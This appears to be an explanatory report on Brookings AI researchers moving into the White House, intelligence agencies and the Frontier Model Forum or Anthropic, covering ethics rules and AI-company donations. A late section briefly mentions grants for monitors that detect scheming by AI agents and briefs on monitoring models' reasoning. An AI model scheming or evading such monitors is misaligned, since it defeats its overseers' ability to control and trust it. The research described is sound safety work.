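# Brookings staff moving between AI policy, government and industry

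## How do people move between Brookings, government and AI companies?

The Brookings Institution is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that researches public policy and writes recommendations for policymakers. Robert S. Brookings founded it in 1916 as the Institute for Government Research, according to Ballotpedia's *Brookings Institution*, and it describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. Since 2018 it has run an Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (AIET), and several of its AI researchers have gone on to jobs in the White House, the intelligence agencies and the AI industry. Brookings has also hired AI officials from government. This movement of people between government and the organisations that advise it, lobby it or operate under its rules is usually called the revolving door.

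### Brookings and its AI researchers

In a news release, Brookings (2025) named Elham Tabassi, until then chief AI advisor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the new director of AIET. Brookings described AIET as "institution-wide" because it cuts across the institution's research programs, which include Foreign Policy and Governance Studies. At the same time, Tabassi became a senior fellow in the Global Economy and Development program.

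AIET does its own research, convenes discussions and connects the Brookings centers that work on AI. Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology* lists seven of these centers. The Center for Technology Innovation is part of Governance Studies. The Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology and the John L. Thornton China Center are part of the Foreign Policy program, whose readers include senior national security officials, according to Scoville Fellowship's *Brookings Institution*. The other four cover education, sustainable development, Africa, and regulation and markets. A scholar can therefore write about AI at Brookings for years without holding an AIET title, so a count of departures from AIET will be smaller than a count of departures by Brookings people who worked on AI.

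The kind of affiliation matters even more when someone is said to have come "from Brookings". A resident scholar's main job is at Brookings. Nonresident fellows contribute to Brookings while holding a main job elsewhere, often at a university. Visiting fellows usually come for a fixed period, sometimes on leave from another employer. Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) has no separate category for visitors, so their duties depend on whether Brookings treats them as resident or nonresident.

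Announcements tend to blur these distinctions. In September 2023, Brookings' *CTI welcomes two new fellows* (2023) announced two appointments to the Center for Technology Innovation together. Chinasa T. Okolo, who had just finished a doctorate in computer science at Cornell, joined as a fellow. Andrew Wyckoff, a former director of science, technology and innovation at the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, joined as a nonresident senior fellow. Wyckoff had also worked for two US government bodies and, earlier in his career, as a programmer at Brookings. Brookings has restricted how nonresidents use its name. Guidance from Brookings (2016) told them to testify before Congress under their primary affiliation and to keep their online biographies current, including any consulting work.

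### Routes into the White House

The Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023) is the best public account of how outside experts enter the White House. The office, known as OSTP, advises the president and coordinates science and technology policy across agencies.

The president nominates OSTP's director and up to four associate directors, and the Senate must confirm them. By June 2023 only the director had been confirmed, because President Biden had nominated nobody for the other posts. The director had instead created deputy director jobs, which don't require nomination or confirmation, to lead the office's policy teams. A think tank scholar who joins OSTP as a political appointee is more likely to enter at that level or below.

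An ordinary hire joins the career staff, receives a salary funded by Congress, and can stay when a new president takes office. Fellows come for about a year and may be able to stay longer. Most are scientists and engineers who have recently finished a doctorate, though some are experienced people from universities or industry. A scientific society or foundation often pays the fellows.

The last route is a loan from the expert's current employer. Another federal agency can send an employee to OSTP as a "detailee" and usually keeps paying them. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) allows temporary assignments from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits, with the salary paid by OSTP, the home employer or both. Companies cannot lend staff this way. A nonprofit can if one of its principal functions is to provide advice, research or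 education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. A think tank like Brookings could plausibly meet that test. A person on an IPA assignment may run projects and assign work but may not rate employees' performance. The federal guidance that the Congressional Research Service quotes does not address whether they may make policy.

OSTP relies heavily on borrowed staff. In February 2020 it had 4 political staff and 21 career staff, compared with 34 detailees, 4 people on IPA assignments, 5 fellows and 3 consultants. Under Biden, the office had not published such a breakdown by July 2023. Its October 2022 staff list had 136 names, while the budget for that fiscal year estimated 42 full-time-equivalent posts. The gap is too wide for part-time staff, who each count as less than one post, to explain much of it.

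The funding of some IPA assignments has been controversial. Politico reported in 2022 that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had given money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that supported the salaries of officials in the Biden administration. At least two of them worked at OSTP on IPA assignments. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, objected that such staff could shape policy in areas where Schmidt had investments. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, denied any undue influence. It said that 20 other organisations or initiatives had paid into the same fund, that OSTP was "chronically underfunded", and that the office's founding statute allowed the practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that a Brookings fellow was among the critics of Schmidt's role in AI policy. Although companies cannot lend staff themselves,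 money from technology fortunes can still support these assignments through a nonprofit that is eligible to lend.

The OSTP (2023) staff list for October 2, 2023 has nearly 140 names. Fifteen people have "fellow" in their title, and seven are listed only as "consultant". Most of the titles don't show how the person came to OSTP. An "Assistant Director for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence" could be a political appointee, a career employee or someone on loan.

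Neither document identifies the route anyone from Brookings took. Alex Engler, a Brookings AI researcher who took a White House job, is not on the October 2023 list, and the list is not relevant to Jessica Brandt, who went from Brookings to an intelligence post. This matters because the route determines who paid the person and which ethics rules applied.

### Limits on officials

Section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, the main federal statute on officials who leave government, restricts certain dealings with the government on behalf of a new employer. The section itself bars no employee, of any rank, from accepting work with any employer, according to *Summary of the Seeking Employment and Post-Employment Restrictions*, an ethics guide for federal staff.

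On his first day in office, President Biden issued an executive order, *Ethics Commitments by Executive Branch Personnel* (2021), that required political appointees to sign a pledge. The pledge lengthened some of the statute's limits and added others. The table lists the main limits on people leaving government.

| What the former official may not do | Section 207 | Extra limit under the 2021 pledge |
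|---|---|---|
| Represent others before the government on a specific matter they personally worked on | For life | None |
| Represent others on a specific matter that fell under their official responsibility | Two years | None |
| Contact their old agency on another's behalf, if they were "senior" | One year | Two years, with senior White House staff also off limits |
| Help others behind the scenes to lobby officials whom they may not contact themselves | No general ban | One year, for senior and very senior appointees |
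| Act as a registered lobbyist toward political appointees | No general ban | Two years or the rest of the administration, whichever is longer |

"Senior" officials include most of those on the top federal pay schedule and anyone who earns at least 86.5 percent of the rate for that schedule's second level, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment*. The statute itself sets a two-year limit for "very senior" officials, which extends to high-ranking officials across the executive branch.

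The lifetime ban covers only a "particular matter", which typically means a specific proceeding or transaction between identified parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. A contract with an AI company would qualify, but a general AI policy, such as a voluntary risk-management framework, normally would not. An official who had spent two years writing such a framework could therefore join a company that uses it and discuss it with the government, although a former senior official would still face the one-year limit on contact with their old agency.

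Limits that apply only to lobbying also miss most people. The Congressional Research Service found that about 92 percent of the Cabinet department officials in a dataset covering the George W. Bush and Obama administrations never registered as lobbyists, before or after their service. Congress has had a reason to keep the rules narrow. In 1977, a Senate committee argued that overly strict conflict-of-interest standards can drive experienced people away from public service.

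The pledge restricted people entering government more than the statute does, since the statute mainly covers those who leave. For two years, an appointee could not take part in a specific matter to which a former employer was a party, and the order counted almost any private meeting or communication with that employer about official duties as such a matter. A resident Brookings scholar who became a political appointee would have had to avoid one-to-one policy meetings with Brookings, but could have attended a session on general policy that was open to all interested parties. The pledge did not prevent the appointee from reading Brookings reports or acting on them. The director of the White House budget office could waive any of the pledge's terms in writing, and the waiver had to be open to the public within ten days.

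Two gaps in the pledge matter for think tanks. It defined a former employer as one that the person had served as an employee, officer, director, trustee or general partner in the previous two years. A nonresident fellow who held none of these roles may not have had to stay away from Brookings, unless the work counted as consulting, which came under a parallel rule on former clients. The pledge also bound only full-time, non-career appointees, so it did not cover career hires and, under the order's definition, would not have covered most fellows or people on loan. It is impossible to tell whether the pledge covered a Brookings scholar without knowing how they entered the White House.

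President Trump revoked the pledge in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and did not revive the one from his first term, according to Sludge's *Revolving Door* (July 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues complained in *Letter from Warren, Lawmakers to 16 Inspectors General on Lobbyists* that the second term had "no ethics pledge at all". In *Stopping the Revolving Door* (April 2026), the Campaign Legal Center counted at least 47 former lobbyists among senior political appointees and nominees, and judged that more than 15 would probably have faced a ban or limits under the pledges of the previous three administrations. Section 207 remains in force, as does a federal impartiality rule for career and political staff. Under that rule, officials should for one year stay out of specific matters involving a former employer if a reasonable person would doubt their fairness, unless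 their agency authorises them to take part.

### Brookings' own rules and the direct move to a company

Brookings takes no institutional positions and gives scholars the final say over their research. Its *Research Independence and Integrity Policies* bar staff from lobbying or promoting a donor's interests. As a result, a scholar who has worked only at Brookings would not have been subject to the pledge's tougher entry rules, which applied to people who had recently registered as lobbyists or foreign agents.

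Brookings has much stricter rules on outside work for residents than for nonresidents. Employees and resident affiliates need written approval from their vice president and the general counsel's office before they join any board, advise any government, take paid consulting related to their Brookings work, or earn more than $15,000 from a related activity. They must declare outside activities within ten days of starting at Brookings, update the declaration within thirty days of taking on anything new, and file again every year. Nonresidents file one form a year and another each time they submit something for publication, and need advance approval only if an activity could present a conflict. The lighter rules are sensible enough for people whose main job is elsewhere, but they mean that Brookings knows less about the outside interests of the affiliates who have most of them. The public learns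 about outside activities mainly from a scholar's page on the Brookings website, where relevant activities that needed approval must appear within thirty days and should ordinarily stay up for at least a year after they end.

The current text dates from July 2025, so earlier versions applied to people who left before then. It has no cooling-off period for scholars who leave and no specific rule on job talks.

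These rules place very few limits on a scholar who goes straight from a think tank to a company or an industry body, as Chris Meserole did when he left AIET to lead the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit on AI safety and security that the leading AI companies support. Section 207 applies to such a scholar only if they previously worked as a federal official, and the same was true of the pledge while it lasted. The Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't prohibit anything, but it may require the scholar to register and file regular reports if they later lobby, as it does of anyone else.

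The rules are harder to apply before a scholar leaves. A scholar who is negotiating a job with an AI company while writing about AI regulation would seem to have a conflict of interest under Brookings's definition, which includes the mere appearance of improper influence. The scholar would then have to tell a vice president and the general counsel's office, and could not act for Brookings on the matter. It is less clear whether readers should be told. Scholars should disclose an "outside activity" in any publication to which it directly relates, and the term covers employment, contracting, board service and any other "activity, affiliation or transaction" with an outside party. Job negotiations might fall into that last category, or might not count until the scholar accepts an offer.

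## Who moved between Brookings' AI work and government?

Alex Engler and Jessica Brandt left Brookings for the Biden administration, Engler for the White House and Brandt for an intelligence office. Tarun Chhabra also left Brookings for government. He joined the White House staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy across agencies, and later moved to an AI company. Elham Tabassi moved from NIST to Brookings to lead AIET.

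| Person | Moved from | Moved to | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Engler | Fellow, Brookings Governance Studies | OSTP, probably after October 2, 2023, then the NSC | University of Pennsylvania, from May 2025 |
| Jessica Brandt | Policy director, AIET | Director, Foreign Malign Influence Center, from late 2023 | Council on Foreign Relations, after the 2024 election |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief AI advisor, NIST | Director, AIET, from March 2025 | Still director in August 2026 |

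### Alex Engler

Engler spent about ten years as a data scientist in policy research organisations and government, and taught at the University of Chicago and Georgetown. Brookings' *Alex Engler* lists him as a former fellow in the Center for Technology Innovation. His reports there dealt with the government's role in overseeing AI, and his subjects included audits of hiring algorithms and mandatory AI disclosure, according to *Alex Engler*, a profile from ITIF, a technology policy think tank.

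Hiring algorithms sort or score job applicants, for example by ranking their CVs. An audit can compare how often the software passes applicants of different sexes or races. If it passed 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's rate would be 60 percent of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of possible discrimination. A vendor that audits its own product can choose a flattering test, which is one argument for government involvement.

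Mandatory disclosure usually means a legal duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The two ideas support each other, because applicants who don't know that software screened them are unlikely to challenge the result. Engler was also concerned that the public knows little about how digital platforms affect society, and wrote about ways to change that.

He testified about AI at work before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. His witness biography, EEOC's *Alex C. Engler*, says he had recently "worked on the EU AI Act" in Berlin and Brussels. The Act is the European Union's general law on AI, with stricter duties for riskier uses. His work on it appears to have been research rather than drafting, since ITIF describes a plan to study the regulation at the Center for European Policy Studies,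 a Brussels think tank, during a leave from Brookings between October 2021 and March 2022. Stiftung Mercator's *Alex C. Engler*, a page from the German foundation that paid for part of his stay, lists among his research questions how well German, EU and international approaches to AI regulation fit together.

Engler also ran a forum on international cooperation in AI governance with Joshua Meltzer and Cameron Kerry. It covered the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan and Singapore. Before entering government, he had worked on domestic AI rules and how they compare with those of US allies.

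In the White House, Engler was first OSTP's assistant director of AI policy and then the NSC's director for democracy and technology. *Welcoming Our New Staff* (2025), from the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, gives the jobs in this order but does not date them. He probably joined OSTP after October 2, 2023, because its staff list for that day omits him. He could have joined and moved to the NSC before then, but ITIF's profile still calls him a Brookings fellow and lists a panel with him in February 2023, which would leave only about seven months for both moves.

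Engler's arrival date affects how much credit or blame he deserves for President Biden's main executive order on AI, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. If Engler arrived after October 2, he had at most four weeks at OSTP before the signing, which is little time to shape a long order that many agencies had to agree on. He could have had much more influence on how agencies carried it out. The Penn biography lists his titles but doesn't describe his work, so it doesn't show whether he pursued audits or disclosure rules in office.

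In May 2025 he became executive director of the Penn center, according to the university's Annenberg School for Communication. If he started at the White House when the staff list suggests, he worked there for about nineteen months at most. The center has about 25 faculty members and studies how people get and share information. Engler told colleagues in *Some News, Regrettably in the Form of a Letter* that the university funds it jointly with the Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and media research. He still held the post in April 2026, when Penn MEDIATED's *A MEDIATED Feed* quoted him on the appointment of a new faculty advisor. In this job he returned to the platform questions he had worked on at Brookings.

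### Jessica Brandt

Brandt's CV, Brookings' *Jessica Brandt*, shows that she advised the institution's president from 2013 to 2017 and was a fellow in Foreign Policy from 2015 to 2019. She then spent two years as head of policy and research for the Alliance for Securing Democracy at the German Marshall Fund, a think tank on transatlantic relations. In 2021 she returned to Brookings as AIET's policy director and a Foreign Policy fellow.

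Although her title referred to AI, most of her published work was about propaganda and foreign interference. Her CV lists 45 selected publications from 2019 to June 2023, and the only one with AI in its title is a 2022 strategy for competing with China, written with Chris Meserole and three others. Much of the rest is about Russian and Chinese messaging. With Valerie Wirtschafter and other colleagues, she studied how Beijing exploited search results to shape views of Xinjiang and COVID-19. She and Wirtschafter also wrote about popular US podcasters who spread Russian claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine.

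This record fits her next job. In late 2023 she became director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, according to The Record's *ODNI appoints new election security leader ahead of presidential race* (2024). The center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, was meant to lead federal efforts against foreign interference in elections and improve coordination among the agencies involved. It dated from 2021 and had an acting director before she arrived.

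An ODNI spokesperson praised Brandt's command of "foreign influence, information operations, and digital authoritarianism" and did not mention AI. Her official ODNI biography, *Jessica Brandt*, also listed interference and digital authoritarianism first among her research interests. She had worked on these subjects at the German Marshall Fund before joining AIET, so ODNI might well have considered her without the AIET post. But her earlier years at Brookings make it harder to separate her expertise entirely from the institution.

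The center had roughly a dozen staff in early 2024. Before the November election, they briefed the House and Senate intelligence committees alongside the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency. They also spoke to state and local election officials and to think tanks, though The Record did not name the think tanks. If Brookings was one of them and Brandt was a political appointee, the pledge's limits on private meetings with a former employer could have applied.

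The center's work covered AI-generated content, though in early 2024 officials spoke of it mainly as a risk. ODNI predicted in that year's threat assessment that Russia would use technologies such as AI to reach Western audiences. When senators asked how adversaries could use AI in elections, FBI Director Christopher Wray said he was not sure he could say anyone had used it specifically to target voters.

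The fullest description of Brandt's work comes from an announcement by her next employer, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank and membership organisation. CFR credits her with leading the intelligence agencies' efforts against foreign influence during the 2024 election, including operations that used AI. She reported directly to the Director of National Intelligence and renewed the center's contacts with technology companies. CFR also describes a new public communication strategy that won praise from both parties. CFR was welcoming a new colleague, so its announcement is weak evidence of how well she performed her duties, though it is a good source for what they were.

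The communication strategy is the closest thing to a link between her Brookings work and her actions in office. As a Brookings scholar, she had testified to Congress that the US should use truthful information to defend its interests. She then ran an office that told the public about foreign influence. But the government had already adopted a similar approach without her. In February 2022 she argued in a piece for Brookings that Washington's campaign of intelligence disclosures was complicating Russia's plans for Ukraine, so her testimony may have recommended more of what officials were already doing.

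Brandt became senior fellow for technology and national security at CFR, where she had started her career in 2006. Her work there covers the security implications of AI and the governance of emerging technologies, so AI is now a bigger part of her job than it was of her Brookings publications.

### Elham Tabassi

Tabassi joined NIST as a bench scientist in 1999 and worked on biometrics, the recognition of people from physical traits. She invented a method for measuring fingerprint image quality that is now a global standard. She later became chief of staff and then associate director for emerging technologies at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, according to Brookings' *Elham Tabassi*.

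Her best-known work in government is the AI Risk Management Framework, on which she was lead author. It is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and it has four functions, called "govern" (setting out who is responsible for risk), "map" (describing the setting in which a system will operate), "measure" (testing the system's risks) and "manage" (responding to those risks). A company that used AI to screen job applicants could map the groups the tool might harm, measure differences in their success rates, and then fix or withdraw the tool. Organisations can include the kind of audit that interested Engler when they follow the framework, but it does not require one.

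Tabassi also helped coordinate AI policy outside NIST. She was the first federal AI standards coordinator, co-chaired a White House council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI, and sat on the task force for a proposed national AI research resource. She was also chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST to evaluate advanced AI. Brookings doesn't mention that role in its announcement of her appointment or its profile of her.

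Brookings announced Tabassi's appointment on January 30, 2025, ten days after President Trump returned to office, and she started on March 10. Cecilia Rouse, the president of Brookings, cited Tabassi's expertise and her "strong reputation among policymakers, researchers, and AI developers". Tabassi had built much of that reputation at NIST, so Brookings gained standing with officials and companies from her work in government.

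Biden's ethics pledge did not cover Tabassi, a career civil servant, but Section 207 did. Its lifetime ban would normally allow her to discuss the framework with the government on Brookings' behalf. The ban could apply to an agreement between the AI Safety Institute and one company to test that company's models, if she had personally worked on the agreement.

A less formal conflict can arise when AIET studies federal AI policy, because its director wrote one of the main documents. Her authorship is well known and prominent in her biography, so readers can allow for it. Her knowledge of how that document was developed also helps the research.

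Her outside roles are harder to follow. Brookings' profile lists seven current positions, including steering committee seats at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, and Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The profile's text says that she "remains a vice-chair" of the OECD's working party on AI governance, but its list puts that role among her past positions. *Elham Tabassi*, a profile on the OECD's AI website, gives her Brookings job but still classes her as a government representative. Both discrepancies are probably just due to outdated entries.

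At Brookings, Tabassi researches how to prepare people and society for a future shaped by AI. In September 2026, she and Kyle Chan, another Brookings expert, discussed runaway AI, government regulation and competition with China on the institution's podcast, in *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). A month earlier, the author page *Elham Tabassi* on Lawfare, a national security law site, still described her as AIET's director.

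Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 people who had overseen AI at federal agencies, and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. Engler and Brandt did not hold such posts, but both went on to research organisations and kept working on technology and democracy or security. Tabassi made a larger change, leaving a technical agency after 25 years to lead policy research, but her subject stayed the same.

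## Who moved from Brookings into the AI industry?

Chris Meserole, Tarun Chhabra and Anton Korinek all had ties to Brookings before they went to work for the AI industry, but only Meserole moved directly from one to the other. Chhabra joined Anthropic about six years after he left Brookings. Korinek joined Anthropic from the University of Virginia, where he was a professor while affiliated with Brookings.

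### Chris Meserole

On October 25, 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Meserole would be the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, which they had launched that July. Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time. In their joint statement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the companies mentioned only one of his previous jobs, director of AIET.

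Some of his best-documented work at Brookings dealt with governments that use technology to control people. *Exporting digital authoritarianism* (Polyakova and Meserole, 2019) compared China's and Russia's methods. China had combined online censorship with camera networks and was investing in AI that could identify individuals and track them across video feeds. At least 18 countries used Chinese surveillance systems. Russia relied more on repressive laws and the intimidation of internet providers. Polyakova and Meserole thought the Russian approach might suit more governments in the long run because it costs less and needs no national firewall.

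They wanted democracies to tighten export controls on such technology, impose sanctions on repressive governments and their suppliers, and develop a competing model of digital governance. Their proposals did not target American AI developers, but could have cost some Western firms business, since some Chinese surveillance products depended on Western chips and sensors.

His other large project was closer to the Forum's work. Since October 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a "track 2" dialogue, an unofficial one between experts, on AI and national security. In Brookings' January 2025 discussion *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, Ryan Hass of Brookings called Meserole one of the "key drivers" behind the dialogue. Explaining his reasons, Meserole said he had worried that the United States and China would build up military AI without talking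 to each other, and that a misunderstanding could lead to a conflict neither wanted. He also thought that new norms could start between the two leading powers and spread, as had happened with nuclear nonproliferation.

The participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms, so they wrote a glossary, published in August 2024. The Forum was also working on shared definitions when it hired Meserole, and its member companies had just agreed on one for "red teaming", the structured probing of an AI system for harmful capabilities.

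Meserole seems to have stayed in the dialogue after changing jobs. It had met 11 times by January 2025, and he recalled taking part in about that many conversations. Brookings listed him as a former expert and Hass mentioned his new job, so the audience could tell he no longer spoke as a Brookings scholar. The dialogue had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

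According to his official biography, Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, he also has a background in machine learning and co-led an international group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism. He might therefore have been a candidate for the Forum job without AIET. But he helped start the dialogue while at Brookings and ran its AI initiative until the Forum hired him, so Brookings probably contributed more to his move than to Chhabra's or Korinek's.

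### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, and the Forum still has these six members. Applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and are committed to safety, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. The members' fees fund the Forum, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees Meserole, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. He therefore answers to the AI companies collectively, which gives him more distance from any one of them than its own employees would have.

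Brookings is a 501(c)(3) charity, while the Forum is a 501(c)(6), the tax category for trade associations, which may lobby without the limits that charities face. The Forum says it does not lobby, but it does try to inform policy. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists five responses to government consultations and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. The Lobbying Disclosure Act generally exempts both kinds of communication. Four of the five responses went to NIST or its AI center. Elham Tabassi, who now has Meserole's old job at Brookings, was still at NIST when the Forum sent the first two.

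The founders gave Meserole four tasks: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and support the use of AI on society's biggest problems. The mission he described in Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) is limited to safety and security and omits the fourth task.

Between his appointment and the end of July 2026, the Forum published 17 issue briefs and five technical reports. An early brief explained how to measure the computation used to train a model. Much of the later work is about "frontier AI frameworks", in which companies set out how they will manage the most severe risks, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become too dangerous without further safeguards. The briefs from 2026 cover the security of AI agents and whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. The Forum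 also has a framework, probably newer because the publications list omits it, for rating how serious it is when someone gets past a model's safeguards against hacking.

In March 2025 the Forum also announced an information-sharing agreement, and it has since reported on the exchange of information about threats and vulnerabilities. Meserole's own assessment, in *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, is that the Forum played a "key role in pioneering" frontier AI frameworks. The publications are good evidence that rival companies can cooperate on written guidance, but it is hard to tell from them whether any company delayed or changed a model as a result.

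The companies announced the AI Safety Fund on the same day as Meserole's appointment. The fund had more than $10 million for outside research, mainly on better ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. The four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Eric Schmidt and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn contributed. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation planned to contribute but had not yet formally committed.

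The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, described this administration as independent. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The companies' own association now manages money for independent tests of their models, though this is not evidence that they wanted more control, because Meridian's closure explains the change.

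In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum named 11 more recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, for grants totaling more than $5 million. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio, which is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

### Tarun Chhabra

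Chhabra has spent most of his career in government. He wrote speeches for the secretary of defense from 2013 to 2015 and then worked on strategic planning and human rights at the NSC until 2017, according to Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*. From 2017 to 2019 he directed Brookings' Project on International Order and Strategy. He then spent two years as a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies the security effects of new technologies, before returning to government.

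He returned to the NSC in 2021 and became its coordinator for technology and national security. According to the Aspen Security Forum's profile *Tarun Chhabra*, he led the development of US policy on export controls and on inbound and outbound investment. He also coordinated strategy for technology competition with China, particularly in AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum science. He left in 2025 and was head of national security policy at Anthropic by February 2026.

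Brookings deserves very little credit for Chhabra's path. He had worked at the NSC before he arrived, so he did not need Brookings to get in, and his Brookings project was about international order. CSET was a closer match for his second NSC job. His four years of White House work on AI and chips are also a more obvious reason for an AI company to want him than a think tank post he left in 2019. Brookings did give him somewhere to work between two Democratic administrations, as Washington think tanks often do for former officials.

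Tarun Chhabra's affiliations can appear in an order that would mislead a hurried reader. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, titled its February 2026 biography of him *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution*. Hoover is a think tank at Stanford University. The opening sentence lists Anthropic second, and Brookings comes last in the biography. The order matters because Anthropic has an interest in the commission's subject. In March 2026, it named export controls among the areas where it has policy priorities. The biography does disclose his job at Anthropic, though, and Aspen's page lists Anthropic first.

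### Anton Korinek

Korinek is an economist who studies how AI affects the economy and how to steer it towards shared prosperity. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that he was joining its Economic Research team, on leave from the University of Virginia, to lead work on how "transformative AI could reshape the very nature of economic activity". The team is part of the Anthropic Institute, a new unit that studies the effects of powerful AI on society. The announcement mentioned his university post but not Brookings.

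Before his appointment, Anton Korinek was already a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. His Brookings profile disclosed this, so a reader of his Brookings papers who looked him up could have learned of the connection. Anthropic knew his work firsthand from the council, which explains the appointment better than his Brookings affiliation does.

His status at Brookings is unclear. In March 2026 the profile listed him as an "Expert", without a fellow's title, and none of its three current positions was at Brookings. It did not yet include his new job. But it also did not label him a former expert, as Brookings had labelled Meserole. His formal affiliation has probably ended, while his author page remains online.

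Because Korinek is on leave, he can return to his professorship. If he then wrote for Brookings about AI and jobs, he would be doing so soon after working for an AI company.

### What AI companies give Brookings

Brookings gets more than 80 percent of its revenue from gifts and grants, according to its *Donor FAQs* (2023). Four of the Forum's six members have been among the larger donors. Brookings publishes the amounts in bands, which cover cash, contracts and donated goods or services. The figures below come from Brookings (2023) for late 2022, Brookings (2024) for late 2023, the *Honor Roll* (Brookings, 2026) for the year to June 2025, and Brookings (2026) for late 2025.

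| Donor | July–December 2022 | July–December 2023 | July 2024–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Under $5,000, from the AmazonSmile Foundation | None listed | $500,000–$999,999 | $500,000–$999,999 |
| Google | $500,000–$999,999 | $2 million or more from Google.org, plus $250,000–$499,999 from the company | None listed | $500,000–$999,999 from Google.org |
| Meta | $250,000–$499,999 | $100,000–$249,999 | $250,000–$499,999 | Under $500,000, if any |
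| Microsoft | $2 million or more | None listed | $100,000–$249,999 | Under $500,000, if any |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | None listed | None listed | None listed | Under $500,000 each, if any |

Microsoft, Google and Meta together gave Brookings at least $2.75 million in the second half of 2022. That is at least 3 percent of Brookings' 2023 revenue, which Ballotpedia puts at $89.4 million. The true share could be much higher because the top donation band has no upper limit. In the year to June 2025, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave between $850,000 and about $1.75 million, less than 2 percent of the $98.8 million that Brookings spent in 2023. These are modest shares of the whole budget, but the gifts could matter much more to a small program that depends on them.

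The donor lists do not give the purpose of each gift, but the purpose of one Google grant is public. On September 11, 2023, *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI* (Gosselink, 2023) announced a $20 million fund for think tanks and universities that study AI. The money came from Google.org, the company's charitable arm, and Brookings was one of the first ten recipients. The topics included which "governance structures" best promote responsible AI innovation. The grant probably accounts for some of the $2 million or more that Google.org gave Brookings in that half-year, though it is not clear whether AIET received any of it.

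Six weeks later, Google and three other companies announced that they had hired Meserole, AIET's director. The fund supported nine other organisations at the same time, so the grant is weak evidence of any connection with his appointment. But Brookings was accepting Google's money for AI policy research around the time Meserole was presumably discussing a job with a group that included Google. By April 2026 the fund had grown to more than $35 million. *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026) named four of the new recipients, none of them Brookings.

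### Could jobs and donations soften research?

A scholar who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to offend it, and so does a think tank that wants the company to renew a grant. Research can suffer even if nobody falsifies a finding, because a scholar can soften a recommendation or choose a subject that companies don't mind. Readers have no way to know when a scholar has decided against writing a critical paper.

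The dates limit how far this argument applies to Meserole. The companies launched the Forum on July 26, 2023, so the prospect of leading it is unlikely to have affected more than his last few months at Brookings, and it cannot explain what he wrote in 2019. He might already have hoped for some other technology job, but his paper with Polyakova criticised governments and the firms that supply them with surveillance tools, and contained little about his future employers that he could have softened. A sceptic could answer that the choice of subject was itself convenient for American companies, though Anthropic, at least, did not yet exist.

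After the Tech Transparency Project reported that some groups had disappeared from Google's list of donation recipients, the company told CNBC that it funds groups that "advocate for pro-innovation policies" and that the groups change according to where its contributions "will have the most impact". The statement was about hundreds of organisations and did not mention Brookings, but it suggests that Google sees its giving partly as a way to promote policies it likes. That is in some tension with Gosselink's promise to support "independent thinkers".

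Donors can also influence what a think tank studies without changing its conclusions. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue with Tsinghua, told the January 2025 audience that the project began in a conversation he had with "a very senior leader in town". Colin Kahl of Brookings, introducing him, had reminded the audience that Brookings is committed to independence and that speakers' views are their own. Minderoo is not an AI company, but a grant from one could shape a research agenda in the same way.

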